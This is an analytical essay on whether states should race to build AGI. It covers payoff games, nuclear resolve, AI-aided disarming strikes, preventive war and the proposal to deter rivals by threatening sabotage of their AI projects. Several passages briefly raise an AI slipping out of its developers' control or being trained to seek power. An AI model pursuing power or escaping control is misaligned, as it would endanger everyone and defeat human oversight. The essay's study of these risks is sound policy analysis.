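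Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to ask whether a country should race to build AGI first. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. They then lower the payoff when both countries race, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

| What the country and its rival do | Payoff to the country, as supporters of racing see it | Revised payoff |
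|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Only the country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with the revised payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back can make the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does. Holding back is then the better choice if it lowers the rival's chance of racing below two-thirds. This figure is only an illustration, because the payoffs are meant to show an order of preference, not exact values.

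### Why resolve matters more than strength

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons changed war because a state could use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea can now threaten a determined great power with terrible damage even while losing on the battlefield, whereas before 1945 a country that small and poor would have needed a powerful ally to protect it.

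In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions. The stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about winning. In the auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis also held that resolve decides such contests more than strength does.

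A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a state can either give way in a dispute or hold firm. Winning is worth V to it, and a nuclear war would cost it C. Holding firm makes sense as long as the chance of war is below

V / (V + C)

Suppose the loss from nuclear war, C, is 100 for both sides. A follower defending something with a value, V, of 20 should accept a risk of war of up to about 17 percent. A leader that values the same thing at only 5 should accept less than 5 percent. If the follower raises the risk to 10 percent, perhaps by putting its nuclear forces on alert, the leader should back down. The size of the leader's economy matters only if it changes V or C.

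The United States is much stronger than Russia, but Russia cares more about Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons but did not send its own troops to fight, partly because it feared a nuclear war. Russia's nuclear threats also had limits, since they did not stop the weapons from arriving.

In practice, neither side knows the other's V or C, and both have reason to exaggerate their resolve, so they can end up running a risk that neither would have chosen. Fearon expects AI to be more useful in smaller disputes, such as those over territory of marginal importance.

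### If the leader thinks it can disarm its rival

Lalwani asked the 80,000 Hours audience to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this, and then whether to risk the country on an attack that nobody could rehearse against the real target.

Suppose the system gives the attack a 99 percent chance of destroying the rival's entire nuclear arsenal, and a failure would leave one submarine that could kill 50 million people. The expected loss is 1 percent of 50 million, or 500,000 deaths. But the president might also think there is a 20 percent chance that the system has an unnoticed flaw, such as mistaking decoys for launchers, that would make the attack fail. That raises the total chance of failure to 20.8 percent and the expected loss to 10.4 million deaths.

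| Chance of success the system reports | Expected deaths if the system is sound | Expected deaths with a 20% chance of a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million | 14 million |
| 99% | 500,000 | 10.4 million |
| 99.9% | 50,000 | 10.04 million |

Once the reported figure is high, raising it further barely reduces the expected loss, because most of the remaining danger comes from the hidden flaw. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and simulations of it would depend on assumptions nobody could check.

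The leader could test parts of the plan, though, by tracking the rival's launchers for a year and comparing the results with its spies' reports. If the system was right every time, the president might lower the 20 percent to 5 percent. But the leader could not observe how the rival would hide its forces in a war, or practise destroying all of them at once.

The calculation so far assumes that doing nothing is safe. In a crisis, the president might think there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is about to launch everything and kill 100 million people. Waiting would then mean 30 million expected deaths, and even the doubtful attack would look better. Fearon thinks a war is more likely to start this way, from each side's fear that the other will strike first, than from a planned attack in peacetime. An untested ability to disarm a rival might therefore go unused for years and then help start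 a war in a crisis.

### Gaining leverage without attacking

A leader might benefit from being able to destroy part of its rival's nuclear arsenal, even if it never did so. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which means being able to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear forces so that fewer could strike back. Its supporters think this makes American threats more believable, because the United States would have less to fear from a war.

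The formula for resolve shows why this could work. If AI cut the leader's cost of war from 100 to 10, the leader should accept a risk of up to 33 percent for something worth only 5, compared with the follower's 17 percent. It would win the auction even though it cared less. Much of this advantage depends on what the follower believes. If the follower wrongly thought its weapons were easy to find, it might give way to a leader that could not find them, but it might also fire them early for fear of losing them.

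Most academic specialists doubt that the cost of war, C, would fall so far. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of 1,550 Russian warheads, about 155 would survive, enough to devastate every large American city. On this view, such a strike might reduce C only from 100 to 90. Damage limitation is more plausible against a small arsenal, where destroying 90 percent could leave only a few weapons.

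The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents the strongest case against relying on nuclear deterrence. It accepts that a disarming attack would probably be too uncertain to attempt, but argues that nuclear weapons only give the trailing state more time. During the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to protect its forces against them. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. A trailing state with good AI could use the extra time to invent new protections, while one without it would fall further behind.

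The leader could meanwhile make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. By the formula, a follower that would run a 17 percent risk for something worth 20 should run only about a 2 percent risk for a tenth of it. The leader could also use hard-to-trace cyberattacks to slow the follower's economy, or AI-written propaganda to persuade its elite that resistance was hopeless. The essay concedes that the leader could easily misjudge how many demands the follower would accept. The follower might treat even the first small demand as a test of whether it would resist the rest.

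The essay ranks the nuclear powers by how well they could withstand this pressure. China could probably withstand it, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy might become obsolete and its government might collapse, as the Soviet government did. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or cut off from trade.

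The Soviet example is less encouraging for a technological leader than the essay suggests. The Soviet Union collapsed, but Russia kept the nuclear weapons, and 35 years later the United States still can't dictate to it. North Korea's economy has been obsolete for decades, yet the state has survived, with help from Chinese food and fuel. Economic pressure might eventually bring down a government, but the leader couldn't count on controlling the next government.

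The size of the lead a state needs also depends on how much it fears retaliation. A commenter on the essay notes that AI systems could be restored from backups after a war. A government that cared little about its citizens and no longer needed their labour might therefore be willing to attack with a much smaller lead than a democracy would need.

### Larger arsenals and faster launches

A follower can build more weapons if it doubts it could retaliate after a first strike. China has about 600 warheads. If a first strike would destroy 90 percent of them, 60 would survive. If better AI raised the share destroyed to 95 percent, China would need 1,200 warheads for 60 to survive, and at 99 percent it would need 6,000.

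China is already expanding its arsenal, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. It never covered China. Russia can now legally put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is quicker than building new missiles but gives an attacker more to gain from destroying each one. If the United States builds enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, each will face a larger American force than one built to deter it alone.

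Followers have other ways to respond. Fearon thinks Russia developed unusual weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo partly because the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. He adds that a desperate state could hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

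The rival's cheapest response is to prepare to fire sooner. It could adopt launch on warning, or let lower-ranking commanders launch without orders from the top. Both make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but also make accidental war more likely. If such changes added a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one over twenty years would be about 18 percent. The leading state would probably be the target, so a larger lead could leave it less safe.

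### Preventive attack and the commitment problem

A follower could also try to stop the leader's AI project before it succeeds. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. The Americans who proposed preventive war in the 1940s wanted to preserve a lead, whereas a follower would be fighting to avoid falling hopelessly behind. Mueller's example of such desperation is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

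In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell explained how a war of this kind can start even when both sides fully understand the situation. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today they are equally likely to win, so a war is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). Both would do better to split the prize evenly and get 50 each.

Now suppose that in two years the leader's AI will reduce the follower's chance of winning to 10 percent. War will then be worth nothing to the follower, and the leader will be able to demand almost the whole prize. The leader can promise today to keep the even split, but in two years it will have no reason to honour that promise, so the follower may prefer to fight now. This is the commitment problem, in which a peaceful deal would be better for both sides, but the side gaining power can't credibly promise to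 keep it.

Nuclear weapons make open war much less attractive in this example. If a war did 100 in damage to each side, fighting now would be worth minus 50 to the follower, which is worse than giving up the whole prize. The follower would have less reason to fight if it also expected to keep its second-strike capability, because even with its AI, the leader could not demand everything in two years. A preventive nuclear war makes sense only for a follower that expects to lose its deterrent and thinks domination would be about as bad as the war. Sabotage would do the follower far less harm than war, so it might try sabotage over a much smaller danger.

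Leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely if governments understand how limited AGI's military benefits would be. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous period may come before AGI, when neither side knows how close the other is. She thinks a faster and more open race could reduce the danger by shortening that period. Miles Brundage argues, however, that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety and security. Kreps's argument also seems weaker for AI developed in secret, since a fast race would give each side more reason to hide its progress.

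China may also prefer copying to attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans build AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. The best-documented Chinese actions against American AI companies fit this pattern, since they involved copying models and taking documents, not destroying anything. Stokes found that AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not yet its main goal in AI. If the government doesn't expect AGI to decide China's fate, it has little reason to risk a war over it.

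### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

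Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence. If the state kept control of the AI, it could threaten its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. The threat of intervention alone might be enough to stop the project. If the rivals did act, they could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

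The proposal fits present conditions fairly well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most observers put American AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. But better security would make sabotage harder. If AI systems found and fixed most of their developers' software flaws, rivals might have to choose between firing missiles and doing nothing. A government could also misread its intelligence, bomb the wrong data centre and start a nuclear war by mistake.

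Sabotage would delay AI more than stop it. Researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and chips would keep improving, so developers would eventually need much smaller data centres to build equally capable systems. They might also learn to spread a training run across many sites. The United States already has so many large data centres that a few small attacks would not cripple its AI industry.

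Deterrence also requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses the difficulty of doing so. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an old one. During the Cold War, by contrast, each side could count the other's missile silos. A follower that couldn't tell when an intelligence explosion had begun might attack too late, or attack a harmless project.

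The leader must also believe that its rivals would act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government that doesn't expect AI to bring domination or catastrophe will not expect anyone to risk a war to stop AI development, so it might push ahead and provoke an attack it could have avoided. They also worry that governments would train their AI systems to fight rivals and seek power, which could make those systems harder to control. But they don't reject MAIM, because a race without deterrence could also end in nuclear war, and a delay would give safety researchers more time.

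Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect threats of sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and want governments to agree on measures that would make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to the charge that they are inventing a new danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting a secret project. They also assume that a follower would attack the leader's AI, when copying it might be more useful.

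Deterring sabotage by threatening punishment would be difficult. An attacker that hides its identity may not fear retaliation, and Mueller notes that a follower might gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for damaging the leader's. The leader could threaten a harsher response, but few governments would believe it would start a major war over an unexplained software failure.

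### Whether the leader could reassure its rivals

A leader could reduce the danger of preventive attack by convincing its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this, and calls the abuse that rivals fear "trampling". The obstacle is the commitment problem, since an aggressive government would make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it was strong enough.

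They compare four kinds of costly signal, in which a state backs up its words by paying something or putting something at risk.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Whether it would restrain an aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The immediate expense of mobilising troops | No |
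| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Valuable assets held by a third party | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain from domination |

Suppose domination is worth 100 more than restraint to an aggressive leader. If breaking its promise would cost it 30 in lost reputation, it would still gain 70 by breaking it. If it had instead spent the 30 in advance, it would gain the full 100, because the money would be gone either way. Sunk and instalment costs work in many ordinary disputes because a state that isn't serious won't pay them. Here, the aggressive leader would pay them willingly because it has the most to gain from preventing an early attack.

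Reassurance also has to last, because a rival might trust the current president but not the next one, or fear that any president would change once domination became possible. Trusting today's government therefore gives a rival little assurance about how the country would behave with far more power.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and more information about secret weapons programmes. These measures would not physically stop a determined president, but having to break several rules and mislead Congress would make a secret attack harder to prepare.

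Their more ambitious proposals would require the United States to give up some control. It could keep some of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But the world's AI computing power is growing so quickly that chips that provide 10 percent of the total today would provide less than 2 percent after two years, so the United States would have to keep adding more. Other proposals include weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that automatically disable American data centres if the United States strikes first, though an enemy would have a strong incentive to try to fool such systems.

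A country could in principle go further and build AI that was unable or unwilling to help it dominate others, but nobody knows how to guarantee this to rivals. They would have to verify it without learning how to build the AI themselves, and would need some assurance that no secret system existed. Even a harmless-looking research model might design technology that the military could later turn into weapons.

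Reassurance is more promising when the rival is unsure that it faces a threat. Suppose a preventive attack would succeed but do the rival 20 units of harm, while domination would do it 100. The rival should attack only if the chance of domination is above 20 percent. If it sees a 70 percent chance that AI could make domination possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 70 percent chance that the United States would use the advantage, the chance of domination is about 34 percent. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 40 percent, the chance of domination would fall just below the 20 percent threshold. The United States would need only partial trust from its rival, and might need it only until the rival caught up.

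American policy now sends mixed signals. Golden Dome gives rivals reason to think the United States wants to escape retaliation, even if the programme can't stop a large attack. Stokes recommends talking with China about AGI, but also running an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from building it, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Each proposal may make sense for a country that fears losing its lead, but Chinese officials are likely to give the exercise more weight than the talks. Mueller similarly warns that rivals believe actions over words, and that a country can't fully protect its AI industry while leaving it vulnerable enough to reassure them.

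In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Patell and Guest consider private assurances weak evidence of intentions, since they require no sacrifice. But through regular talks, each government could learn how worried the other was, and the two could negotiate stronger commitments before either felt it had to act.
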